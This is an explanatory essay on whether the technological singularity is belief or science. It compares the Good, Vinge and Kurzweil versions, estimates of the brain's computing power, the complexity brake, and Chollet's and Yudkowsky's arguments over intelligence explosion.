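# Is the Singularity a Matter of Belief or of Science? The Argument That Computing Power Is Not Intelligence

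## What singularity claims say and what their critics deny

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) is too fast for people to predict or control. The word entered discussions of technology in the 1950s through the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled him saying that accelerating progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" in human history. Some researchers and technologists now expect such a point within decades, and a few executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, said in 2026 that it had already begun. Critics call this a belief rather than a forecast. One of their main objections is that computing power is not intelligence. They argue that a machine can do more arithmetic every year without becoming cleverer, because intelligence depends on how a system is organised.

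Whether that complaint refutes anything depends on what the critic means by it and which singularity claim the critic is addressing, since the word "singularity" covers at least three.

### Three versions of the claim

The oldest singularity claim comes from the statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. The result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion", in which each generation arrives sooner than the last or improves on it by a larger step. Writers today call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI does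 the research that produces more capable AI, which then does that research better.

Good's argument doesn't depend on a trend line, but it does assume that the improvements don't peter out, which his definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the first machine improves on its human designers by one unit, its successor adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. Every generation is better than the one before, yet the total gain never reaches two units. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which is too strong given this gap. The philosopher David Chalmers later stated the argument with the missing premise made explicit.

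Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, also expected a runaway but emphasized how hard it would be to predict what followed. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, described a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while people can run through possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people about as far behind as people have left the animals, so people are badly placed to forecast what those minds would do. Vinge thought that science-fiction writers had noticed this first, when they found that they could not extrapolate past a certain point in the future. He named four ways to reach the singularity: intelligent computers, large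 networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's version is about the pace of technology as a whole. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), describes a future period when technology changes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, in which each advance provides better tools for making the next. Progress therefore grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period instead of adding a constant amount. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress doubles every decade. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so on this estimate each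 century brings about a thousand times as much progress as the one before. He valued the twentieth century at about twenty years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, which gave him his often-repeated figure of twenty thousand years of progress for the twenty-first.

Kurzweil wrote in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that growth rates stay finite and that people can say meaningful things about life after the singularity, which is close to a direct denial of Vinge. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he kept the date of about 2045, called the word "singularity" a metaphor, and described the event as a merger in which people extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud. He also reported that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as when the 2005 book appeared, or between thirteen and fourteen doublings in less than twenty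 years.

People often conflate these versions. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist who counts himself in Good's camp, objected to this and sorted singularity talk into three schools: Accelerating Change (Kurzweil), the Event Horizon (Vinge) and the Intelligence Explosion (Good). He gave each a modest core claim and a strong claim. The core claims fit together well: technology speeds up its own development, minds better than ours would make the future strange, and better minds could build better minds. The strong claims conflict. Kurzweil's is that technology follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions. Vinge's is that nobody can predict anything past the arrival of superhuman minds. Good's, in Yudkowsky's rendering, is that each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, in a chain reaction. Yudkowsky gives the example of a forecaster who extends Moore's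 law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, to the year 2099. If smarter-than-human machines arrive before then, the forecaster contradicts Vinge by making any prediction at all, and contradicts Good by assuming that the new designers work no faster than the old ones.

The conflict affects what counts as evidence. If machines took over the design of computer chips in the 2030s and the price of computation then fell exactly along the curve projected from Kurzweil's past data, he could fairly claim a success. The same result would count against Good, because far better designers would have made no visible difference to the pace. If the time computer speed per dollar takes to double instead dropped within two years from about a year to a few weeks, Good would look right and Kurzweil's dates would be useless. A gentle shortening would not decide between them, because Kurzweil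 already allows for some, with speed per dollar doubling every three years before 1950 and every year by 2001. A smooth curve of rising AI ability therefore supports only Kurzweil's version of the singularity and, once machines do most of the research, counts against Good's.

Yudkowsky also complained of a fourth usage, in which "singularity" means only that something huge and unspecified is about to happen. Listeners dismiss this as "geek religion", which is fair for that usage. He wrote that a thesis needs premises that can be told apart from its conclusion, and his three schools meet that requirement. Any of the three could still be false, but critics have definite claims to dispute.

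### The technical terms

Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations that hardware performs. Engineers count it per second (FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second) or in total (FLOP). An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like the one for long division.

A present-day AI model is in effect a very large formula that takes in text or images as numbers, does a great deal of arithmetic on them, and produces an answer. The formula contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights, and the model's abilities depend on their values. A training algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It runs examples through the model, measures the error, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of operations this process takes. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations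 per second continuously for a hundred days, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 operations.

Researchers test trained models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark covers a narrow range and stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

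Critics use "organisation" to mean everything about a system except its quantity of hardware: the algorithms, the architecture (how the parts of the model connect), the knowledge stored in the weights, the memory, and the system's contact with the world. FLOP measure arithmetic, and the ECI measures test performance. The two sides disagree about how far increasing the arithmetic improves test performance, and about how much of intelligence the tests capture.

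### Three meanings of "computing power is not intelligence"

A critic who says this may mean any of the following:

- (a) Hardware alone is not enough.
- (b) Enlarging present AI systems will not produce the organisation they lack.
- (c) No computer program could be intelligent, whatever its design.

A simple case proves reading (a). Two copies of one model run on identical chips, one with trained weights and the other with random weights. Both perform the same number of operations for every word of output, but the trained copy writes working programs while the other produces gibberish.

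Believers in a singularity have mostly agreed that computing power is not intelligence. Good opened his paper by stating that designing an ultraintelligent machine requires a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted most of the paper to a theory of memory and meaning. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life, but he thought the result might be different if someone cleverly rewired the dog first. The Singularity Institute, the research group that Yudkowsky founded, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight and that Moore's law would not solve.

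Even Kurzweil, the usual target of this complaint, repeatedly conceded that computing power is not enough for intelligence. In *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, he wrote that the architecture and organisation of computing resources matter at least as much as their capacity. In *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), he said that very fast computers would not necessarily give us human intelligence, and that the software had to come from somewhere. He expected scientists to get it by reverse-engineering the brain, in a project comparable to sequencing the genome. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he called sufficient hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

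So (a) does not contradict a singularity. If software is what holds AI back, a singularity might start with a machine that writes better AI software. But (a) does weaken forecasts of the date. Vinge said that he based his thirty-year forecast largely on the steady improvement of hardware, though he also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts. Kurzweil estimated in the same Edge piece that software productivity doubles about every six years and the price-performance of processors about every year. At those rates, software productivity grows by a factor of 4 over twelve years and hardware price-performance by a factor of 4,096. Software productivity measures how quickly programmers get work done, not progress in AI methods, but a gap that large is a good reason to distrust a date based on the hardware curve alone.

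Reading (b) is the claim that bigger versions of today's models, trained on more data with more computing power, will still lack something that intelligence requires. Comparing the two copies of one model can't settle this, because the trained copy got its better weights through computing power used in training. That computing power does produce organisation of a kind, but we need evidence about actual systems to tell whether it produces enough of the right kinds.

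Good leaned against (b), at least in spirit. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The Singularity Institute leaned towards (b), since it expected to need new insight, but it still took an intelligence explosion seriously enough to organise its work around one. Both positions are coherent. If (b) is correct, forecasts that extend the present trend are too early and the decisive advance will come from a different design, which (b) does not rule out. That advance might come decades later, or it might come soon if present systems, despite their defects, help researchers find the design.

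Only (c) denies that. Its best-known defenders are the philosopher John Searle, who argued that following rules for manipulating symbols does not amount to understanding them, and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computation can do. Vinge took them seriously and wrote that if either was right, there might never be a singularity. In that case, he expected to see hardware performance level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, which would leave people with very powerful machines but no runaway.

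Searle's argument rules out less than Vinge conceded. It concerns understanding, whereas Good defined his machine by what it can do. A program that designed better AI than any human team, without understanding anything, would meet Good's definition and could start his intelligence explosion. For (c) to rule that out, it has to mean that no program could do the design work, which is a much stronger claim and gets harder to defend with each newly automated task. Even that claim leaves open Vinge's biological route, in which people improve their own brains.

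In their case for an intelligence explosion, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argued separately that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and that, if it comes, there is a good chance that vastly superhuman AI will follow. The claim that no program could be intelligent directly challenges the first claim. Doubts about enlarging present systems are a reason to lower the odds of human-level AI by that date. But none of the three readings refutes the step from human-level to vastly superhuman AI. A critic who wants to reject that step needs a different argument, about whether improvements compound or run out.

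### Who denies a near singularity, and who denies any

Some critics do reject every singularity, and they need not hold (c) to do so, because they can argue that the gains will run out. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who builds theories of the brain, accepts that machines may improve themselves. But he expects limits on how large and fast computers can be, so self-improvement would only bring them to the same end point a little sooner. Theodore Modis, a forecaster trained in physics, holds that a singularity cannot happen because real growth processes follow S-shaped curves, so what looks like an exponential is the lower half of a curve that will flatten.

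The psychologist Steven Pinker fits less neatly into either camp. He wrote in 2008 that there was not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity, and that processing power is not "pixie dust". His position combines reading (a) with a judgment that the case for a singularity is empty, but it does not prove that a singularity is impossible.

Other critics object to the timetable. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, argued that the study of intelligence gets harder as it advances, and that this "complexity brake" would hold progress well below Kurzweil's curve. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter criticised Kurzweil's reasoning as loose but allowed for a singularity in the distant future. After ChatGPT's release, he came much closer to expecting dramatic change soon. The best-known predicted dates rely on comparing the power of computers with that of the brain.

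## Estimating when computers match the brain, and why critics reject the inference

Forecasters predict when human-level hardware will arrive by estimating how many operations per second a computer would need to do the brain's work, then extending the historical fall in the price of computing to find the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. To get a date for human-level AI, they must also assume that the right software will exist by then, and most critics attack this assumption.

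### Moravec's estimate from the retina

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) looked for a part of the nervous system whose work computers could already do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robotics researchers had written programs that did a similar job.

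A human retina sends signals to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre reports edges or movement in one patch of the image, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so the retina's work comes to:

1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times per second = 10^9 instructions per second

Moravec estimated that a computer would need to run at 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second) to match the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so he concluded that matching the whole brain would take about 10^14 instructions per second.

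Multiplying by volume assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much computing as a cubic millimetre of retina. Moravec could have multiplied by the number of neurons instead. His figures give the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000, which would make the estimate 10^12. He had scaled by neuron count in the 1980s, and Moravec (2004) explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he switched because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The reason is sensible, but with the 1998 figures the choice changes the answer by a factor of a hundred.

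The estimate also amounts to only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron. Moravec conceded that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 precisely timed pulses in a second. He assumed efficient programs that reproduce the combined behavior of a group of a thousand neurons without simulating each one.

Moravec checked his estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, and chess programs on ordinary computers use about 16,000 instructions per position. For chess, Deep Blue was therefore equivalent to an ordinary computer running about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so he took the close contest as support for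 the estimate. This is weak evidence, because nobody had measured that fraction, and a three-hundredth would have sounded just as plausible if the brain estimate had been ten times higher.

### From a speed to a date

Moravec then plotted the price and speed of 150 computers built between 1900 and 1997. The computing power a dollar bought rose a thousandfold from 1900 to 1940 and a millionfold from 1940 to 1980. Computer capacity doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. He set his target at a machine costing about $1,000, reasoning that a machine with human abilities makes economic sense only if it costs less than a human.

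The computers available to individual AI programs had reached about 500 MIPS by 1998. Reaching 10^14 instructions per second requires a 200,000-fold increase, or between 17 and 18 doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, that would take until about 2024. A doubling time of 12 months gives about 2016, and 24 months gives about 2033. Moravec himself predicted the 2020s, with home computers reaching that speed before 2030.

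Critics who dispute only the estimate of the brain's computing power change this date little. If the brain needs a hundred times more than Moravec thought, computers need between six and seven further doublings, which take about ten years at 18 months each. Moravec raised his own estimate twice. In the early 1970s he estimated 10^12 operations per second and thought that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could build such a machine in about ten years. By the mid-1980s he had raised the figure to 10^13 and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised it to 10^14 and lowered the price to $1,000, but still expected to reach it by about 2030, because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

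Moravec's hardware forecast held up well. According to Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a V100, a chip widely used for AI, performed about 10^14 operations per second and cost about $10,000. That is ten times the speed Moravec had forecast in the 1980s for that price, and it came at the early end of his range of dates. The comparison makes his forecast look slightly better than it was, because the chip reaches that speed only on low-precision arithmetic and needs a computer to run it, which adds to the price.

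### Higher estimates of the brain's computing power

Other forecasters start from the connections between neurons. The Foresight Institute's *HEPP human equivalent processing power* bases its estimate on up to 100 billion neurons, each with up to 10,000 connections and firing up to 100 times a second. Multiplying these gives 10^17 signals per second. If each signal takes about one operation, this is closer to a ceiling than an average, because most neurons fire far more slowly most of the time. With 1,000 connections per neuron, the same multiplication gives 10^16, the figure Kurzweil settled on in *The Singularity Is Near*.

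In his exchange with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier on Edge, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020, with the software following around 2030. If the brain needs 10^16 operations per second, he was too optimistic about the hardware. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13, a thousandth of that. Consumer graphics cards were cheaper per operation, but not by nearly enough to close the gap.

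Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the funder Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several ways of making the estimate. He gave most weight to estimating the computation needed to model the brain's signalling in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does, and found 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible on that approach. He gave less weight to methods like Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and partly because nobody knows exactly how much computing it takes to replace a retina. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers than Moravec's.

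Overall, Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, and he saw less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is required. He repeatedly qualified these figures with the phrase "given the right software, which may be very hard to create". He also assumed plenty of memory and connections fast enough to keep the processors busy, which real machines often lack.

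Current supercomputers exceed nearly all of these figures. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) ranked the Chinese machine LineShine first in the world in June, at 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second. Four other machines sustained at least 10^18. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) reported that LineShine kept first place in the November list.

| Estimate of what the brain's work requires | Operations per second | LineShine's speed as a multiple |
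|---|---|---|
| Moravec, early 1970s | 10^12 | 2,200,000 |
| Moravec, mid-1980s | 10^13 | 220,000 |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 | 22,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10^15 | 2,200 |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 220 |
| Carlsmith, top of the plausible range | 10^17 | 22 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance that more is required | 10^21 | 0.002 |

The units differ slightly, since Moravec counted general instructions and TOP500 counts high-precision arithmetic, but that matters little beside gaps of this size.

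Even the last row is within reach of the largest AI data centres, which use lower-precision arithmetic. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) cites an Epoch AI count that puts the two biggest sites at 2.12 million H100-equivalents together. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs about 10^15 low-precision operations per second, so the two sites combined could perform about 2 × 10^21, though their owners divide this capacity among many jobs.

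### What it means that machines passed the estimates

Supercomputers passed Moravec's figure long ago. IBM's Roadrunner reached 10^15 operations per second in 2008, as Big Think noted, but that speed did not make it intelligent. LineShine could run a weather simulation at 20,000 times Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed, and it would still produce only weather forecasts. These machines, like the model with random weights, are fast but not intelligent, so anyone who inferred intelligence directly from speed was wrong.

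Moravec did not make that inference. He wrote in 1998 that supercomputers would be more than powerful enough to imitate a person within a decade, but that nobody would use them for it. He saw no reason to tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to make one artificial human when millions of inexpensive real ones were available. He expected AI to come only after the hardware became cheap, and to need more time even then. In *Rise of the Robots*, he expected machines running 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, two decades or more after the date he gave for the hardware.

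The supercomputer example doesn't confirm the brain estimates either. If a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second can't think, the reason may be that nobody has given it the right program, or that the brain does more computing than the estimates allow. We can't tell which from the machine's failure alone.

Human-level AI does not necessarily require hardware as fast as the brain. Some people argue that because hardware is at least necessary, human-level AI cannot arrive before computers match the brain's speed. But as Carlsmith points out, these methods estimate an amount of computing power that would be enough, and the most efficient way of doing a task need not resemble the brain's. Moravec put a person's speed at general-purpose calculation below one instruction per second, which is why a pocket calculator can beat a brain at arithmetic with a minute fraction of its computing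 power. If engineers found similarly efficient methods for other kinds of thinking, human-level AI could arrive before hardware matches the brain.

Human-level AI could also arrive much later, because creating an AI system usually takes far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of an image-recognition model that uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. A computer just fast enough to run a humanlike mind might be far too slow to create one.

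Training time depends on how efficiently the system learns. At 10^15 operations per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first thirty years. LineShine could do that many in five days. Nobody knows how to write a program that starts with everything a newborn brain starts with and learns as much as a child does from each operation, but if we had one, hardware would not hold up its training.

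### Pinker, Hawkins and Lanier

Pinker made his "pixie dust" remark in a June 2008 special issue on the singularity in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He also compared the singularity to the domed cities and jet-pack commuting that futurists had promised in his childhood. The remark is a fair warning against counting operations and assuming that intelligence will follow. The comparison with jet packs is weaker, because failed predictions about transport are little evidence about computers, whose speed had grown as forecast.

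The best reply to Pinker is that faster hardware has repeatedly made better software possible. Moravec observed that general computing power grew about a hundred-thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, but tight budgets left most AI researchers with machines of about 1 MIPS, and AI made little progress. The power available to AI programs then began to double every year, and they started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles. Programs for reading printed text used hand-built descriptions of letter shapes when computers ran at 10 MIPS, and began to learn the shapes from examples once computers passed 100 MIPS. Moravec's old adviser John McCarthy had held that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins", and that existing computers were already fast enough.

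Moravec's history gives a mechanism that Pinker's remark leaves out. Learning from examples takes a lot of arithmetic, so some methods are useless until computers are fast enough to run them. The history doesn't prove that hardware caused the progress, though, because researchers were also gaining experience and inventing techniques in those years.

Hawkins's objection about the limits on computer size and speed appeared in the same issue. Such limits must exist, but engineers have often expected them too soon. Moravec recalled articles from the mid-1970s warning that chips were near their limit when their smallest features were about 3 micrometres across, and similar articles in 1996, when the features were about 0.1 micrometres. According to Big Think, the supercomputing researcher Thomas Sterling doubted after Roadrunner that machines would reach 10^18 operations per second without a complete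 redesign. He was partly right about the redesign, because four of the five machines that now reach that speed rely on accelerators, chips specialised for doing many calculations at once. Hawkins's objection does not weaken the claim that computers can match the brain, because they have already passed most estimates of its speed. It applies to how much further they could improve, and matters there only if the limits are low.

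Lanier argued that software would hold everything back. In a reply published on Edge, Kurzweil quotes him as complaining that few of the most essential algorithms "have overheads that scale at a merely linear rate", meaning that the work often grows faster than the problem. If a program has to compare every item with every other, ten times as many items take a hundred times as much work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about 32 times as many items. The work grows even faster when a program searches for a plan. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examined every continuation would need about 1,200 times as much computing power to look one move further ahead for each player.

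Kurzweil answered that the brain already works in real time, with connections at least ten million times slower than electronic circuits. Whatever methods the brain uses, the computing they require can't become unmanageable at the scale of human problems. This is a good answer to the claim that human-level intelligence would take an impossible amount of computing, but it doesn't show what the brain's methods are or how much more computing they would need for minds much better than ours.

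A second answer comes from chess, where computers went from feeble play to beating the world champion in forty years. Moravec attributed this to a few good ideas, tuning, stored openings and endings, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines could explore. Exponential growth in computing can sustain steady progress even when each small improvement requires many times more computing than the last. That progress does not accelerate, however, which partly supports Lanier.

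### The complexity brake

In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, the biomedical engineer Loeb (2015) described the singularity argument as combining two exponential trends, one in digital electronics and the other in brain science. Loeb complained that the argument's leading advocates did not work in neuroscience. The trend in brain science is much harder to defend than the one in electronics, and Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves had challenged it in a 2011 essay, *The Singularity Isn't Near*.

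Allen and Greaves argued that human-level software requires a scientific understanding of how human thinking works, and that this understanding doesn't accelerate the way chip performance does. As scientists look deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, which slows their progress. Allen and Greaves called this the complexity brake. For example, if the tools of brain science doubled in power every year, but each step in understanding took twice as much work as the one before, researchers would still take only one step a year.

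Neuroscience offers some evidence for the brake. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. He also described an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated microprocessor, which engineers already understood. The methods did not give a meaningful account of how the chip processes information, even though the researchers could observe and alter every part of it, so better recording equipment alone would not have helped.

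Kurzweil replied to Allen later in 2011 with an argument he had already used against Lanier. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but it grows from a genome that holds far too little information to specify each one. In the version on Edge, he wrote that the human genome contains 800 million bytes, or about 23 million after removing repetition, which is less than the size of Microsoft Word. He concluded that the brain's design must consist of a fairly compact set of rules that build the same kinds of structure repeatedly, and that scientists need to learn only those rules to copy it.

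Kurzweil estimated that a complete list of the brain's connections would be a million times the size of the full genome, and the arithmetic is sound. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing 100 trillion connections would take about 4.6 × 10^14 bytes, more than half a million times the size of the genome.

### Does the genome argument survive?

One objection is that the genome's size may greatly understate what an engineer has to supply, because an adult brain acquires much of its information during growth and through experience.

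Kurzweil accepts the premise, saying that the early wiring includes a great deal of randomness and that the brain then organises itself as the person encounters the world. The randomness doesn't weaken his argument, because an engineer doesn't need to reproduce any particular random detail. Identical twins share a genome, and their brains both work even though the fine wiring differs.

Experience is different because people need it to become competent adults, and it supplies an enormous amount of data. If each of the retina's million signals carries one bit ten times a second, one eye sends the brain 23 million bytes in about 18 seconds. Most of that is repetitive, but it accumulates over years of childhood. Engineers don't have to design this information, but they do have to provide it, along with a system that can learn from it. Given this objection, the genome argument can apply only to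 the innate design, the part a newborn has before learning anything.

Even there, the genome's size can mislead, because a genome does nothing by itself. Living cells read it, and protein chemistry does much of the building. In the same way, a short program can rely on a powerful machine to run it. Using the genome's instructions in a computer would require simulating that chemistry or finding a substitute for it, and the count of 23 million bytes includes neither task.

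The larger problem is that Kurzweil needs the brain's design to be easy to find, and he has shown only that it is small. A safe's combination may be only six digits long and still take a burglar up to a million attempts. Evolution found the brain's design through an immense search. The blog post *The Singularity, AI and IEEE* (2008) attributes this point to *What Is Thought?*, a book by the physicist turned computer scientist Eric Baum, and explains that evolution compressed a huge amount of information into our brains and genes through a process that AI would somehow have to replicate. The post draws a pessimistic conclusion from a crude estimate of the computing power that nature used. Scientists have had the human genome in computer files since the early 2000s and still can't read the brain's design from it. Even the complete wiring diagram of the worm's nervous system, which has only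 about 7,000 connections, has not been enough.

Kurzweil has a good answer to the claim that scientists must understand 100 trillion connections one at a time, but he doesn't answer the complexity brake as an argument about how long understanding the brain will take, since even compact rules can take a century to discover.

In 2011, both sides assumed that the software would come mainly from understanding the brain. AI developers have since relied mostly on training, which Carlsmith describes as turning computing power and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. The complexity brake limits how fast scientists can explain intelligence, so it slows AI only to the extent that engineers need that explanation to build it.

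## What critics mean by saying intelligence depends on organisation

If developers can produce software by training it instead of copying the brain, critics have to name something that training doesn't supply. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, has given the most precise answer because he includes a definition and a test.

### Skill and the ability to acquire it

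In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. His definition has four ingredients: the scope, or range of tasks; the generalisation difficulty, or how far a task differs from what the system has already met; the priors, or knowledge the system starts with; and its experience, or practice. Leaving out the weightings, a system's intelligence is the average, over the tasks it masters, of:

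generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two people start with the same knowledge and reach the same chess rating, one after 100 hours of practice and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but by this measure the first is far more intelligent at chess. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, quotes Chollet as calling intelligence a process and skill its output. The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling* reports that he compares skill to driving on an existing road network and intelligence to building roads to new places.

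Chollet's definition gives "computing power is not intelligence" an exact meaning. More computing power lets developers train a model on more examples, which raises both its skill and its experience, so the ratio of skill to experience may not improve. The definition therefore implies that such a model will do well on tasks that resemble its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones, even ones people find easy.

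Some people who expect an intelligence explosion also define intelligence as a ratio. Muehlhauser and Salamon adopted Yudkowsky's description of it as optimisation power (roughly, the ability to achieve goals) divided by the resources used. On that definition too, extra hardware doesn't by itself make a system more intelligent.

But an explosion requires machines that can design better machines at a price someone will pay, and those machines needn't have a high ratio. A learner that needs ten thousand times as much practice as a person could still design better machines if developers can supply the practice. Chollet's definition allows for that possibility, and he needed other arguments to reject it.

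### Chollet's 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet made those arguments in his essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He claimed that intelligence always belongs to a larger system of body, environment and culture, so improving the brain alone cannot increase it very far. Yudkowsky answered passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was formerly called the Singularity Institute.

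Chollet began by denying that general intelligence exists. He cited the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that this average includes worlds with no patterns in them, and ours has plenty. He used coin flips to show how one method can be more general than another. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and has seen M heads and N tails can estimate the chance that the next flip is heads with Laplace's rule of succession:

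(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 151/227, or about two-thirds, chance of heads. A rule that always answers 73% is ideal for one particular coin and poor for most others, while Laplace's rule can learn any fixed bias. A person can also spot a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails, for which Laplace's rule would give heads about a one-third chance on every flip. No method helps with a patternless sequence, but this hardly matters because the world is full of patterns. Yudkowsky is right here, and the theorem does not rule out a machine with more general abilities than ours.

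Chollet then argued that human intelligence is specialised in being human. He said the brain has built-in expectations about hands, a mouth and a moving head, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Yudkowsky answered that people drive cars, fly aeroplanes and have walked on the Moon, although evolution prepared them for none of this. He added that even if the part of the brain that controls movement could not adapt to eight arms, people could probably learn to steer an octopus-like robot from a console.

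On culture, Chollet pointed to children who grew up without human company and never acquired language. Yudkowsky replied that genes didn't need to encode what every child's surroundings reliably provided, so these cases don't show how much a mind must get from outside. He also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Within three days it played far better than any human, without using the human games that its predecessor, AlphaGo, was first trained on.

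Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can simulate it perfectly and every game has a clear winner. Gaining experience then takes little more than computing time. Chollet's point is stronger where experience is slow or expensive, as in medicine. But the comparison with isolated children doesn't fit current language models, because developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing.

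Chollet also observed that people with exceptionally high IQs don't take over the world. Yudkowsky answered that all human brains have nearly the same size and design, so we can infer little from the differences between people about what a much larger difference would do. Nobody could have learned from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans would build rockets. This reply defeats Chollet's inference, but it isn't evidence that a much larger artificial mind would have a comparable advantage.

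Chollet wrote that no individual could build AI alone, because civilisation does it with books, computers and accumulated science. He concluded that no single AI will build a better AI either. In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a similar distinction between intelligence, meaning an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with tools and other technology.

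Yudkowsky objected that Chollet's conclusion needs a general rule that no single agent can get much further than civilisation has, and that Deep Blue had already broken this rule in chess. He added that Kasparov once beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online, so large groups can be inefficient. These examples refute the general rule but don't settle whether a single agent could outdo civilisation at designing AI, since Deep Blue didn't design its successor. A better reply to Chollet is that AI systems can use civilisation's tools too. If a program can read the published research and run experiments on the same computers as human researchers, techne isn't exclusive to humans.

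Finally, Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI, and that other bottlenecks would stop any runaway. Yudkowsky imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might speed up by a factor of 50 instead of 1,000. Both agree that bottlenecks reduce the gain, but they disagree about how much of it remains, which depends on the returns to research. Chollet's essay does not establish the impossibility claimed in its title.

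### Kelly's denial of a single scale

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017) that intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, so minds cannot be ranked and "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus in order of intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it left several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but it is less capable than people in other ways. Kelly expected engineers to create many new kinds of mind, each better than people in some respects, but wrote that "no one entity will do all we do better". He said belief in a superhuman AI takeover was closer to religion than to a conclusion from evidence.

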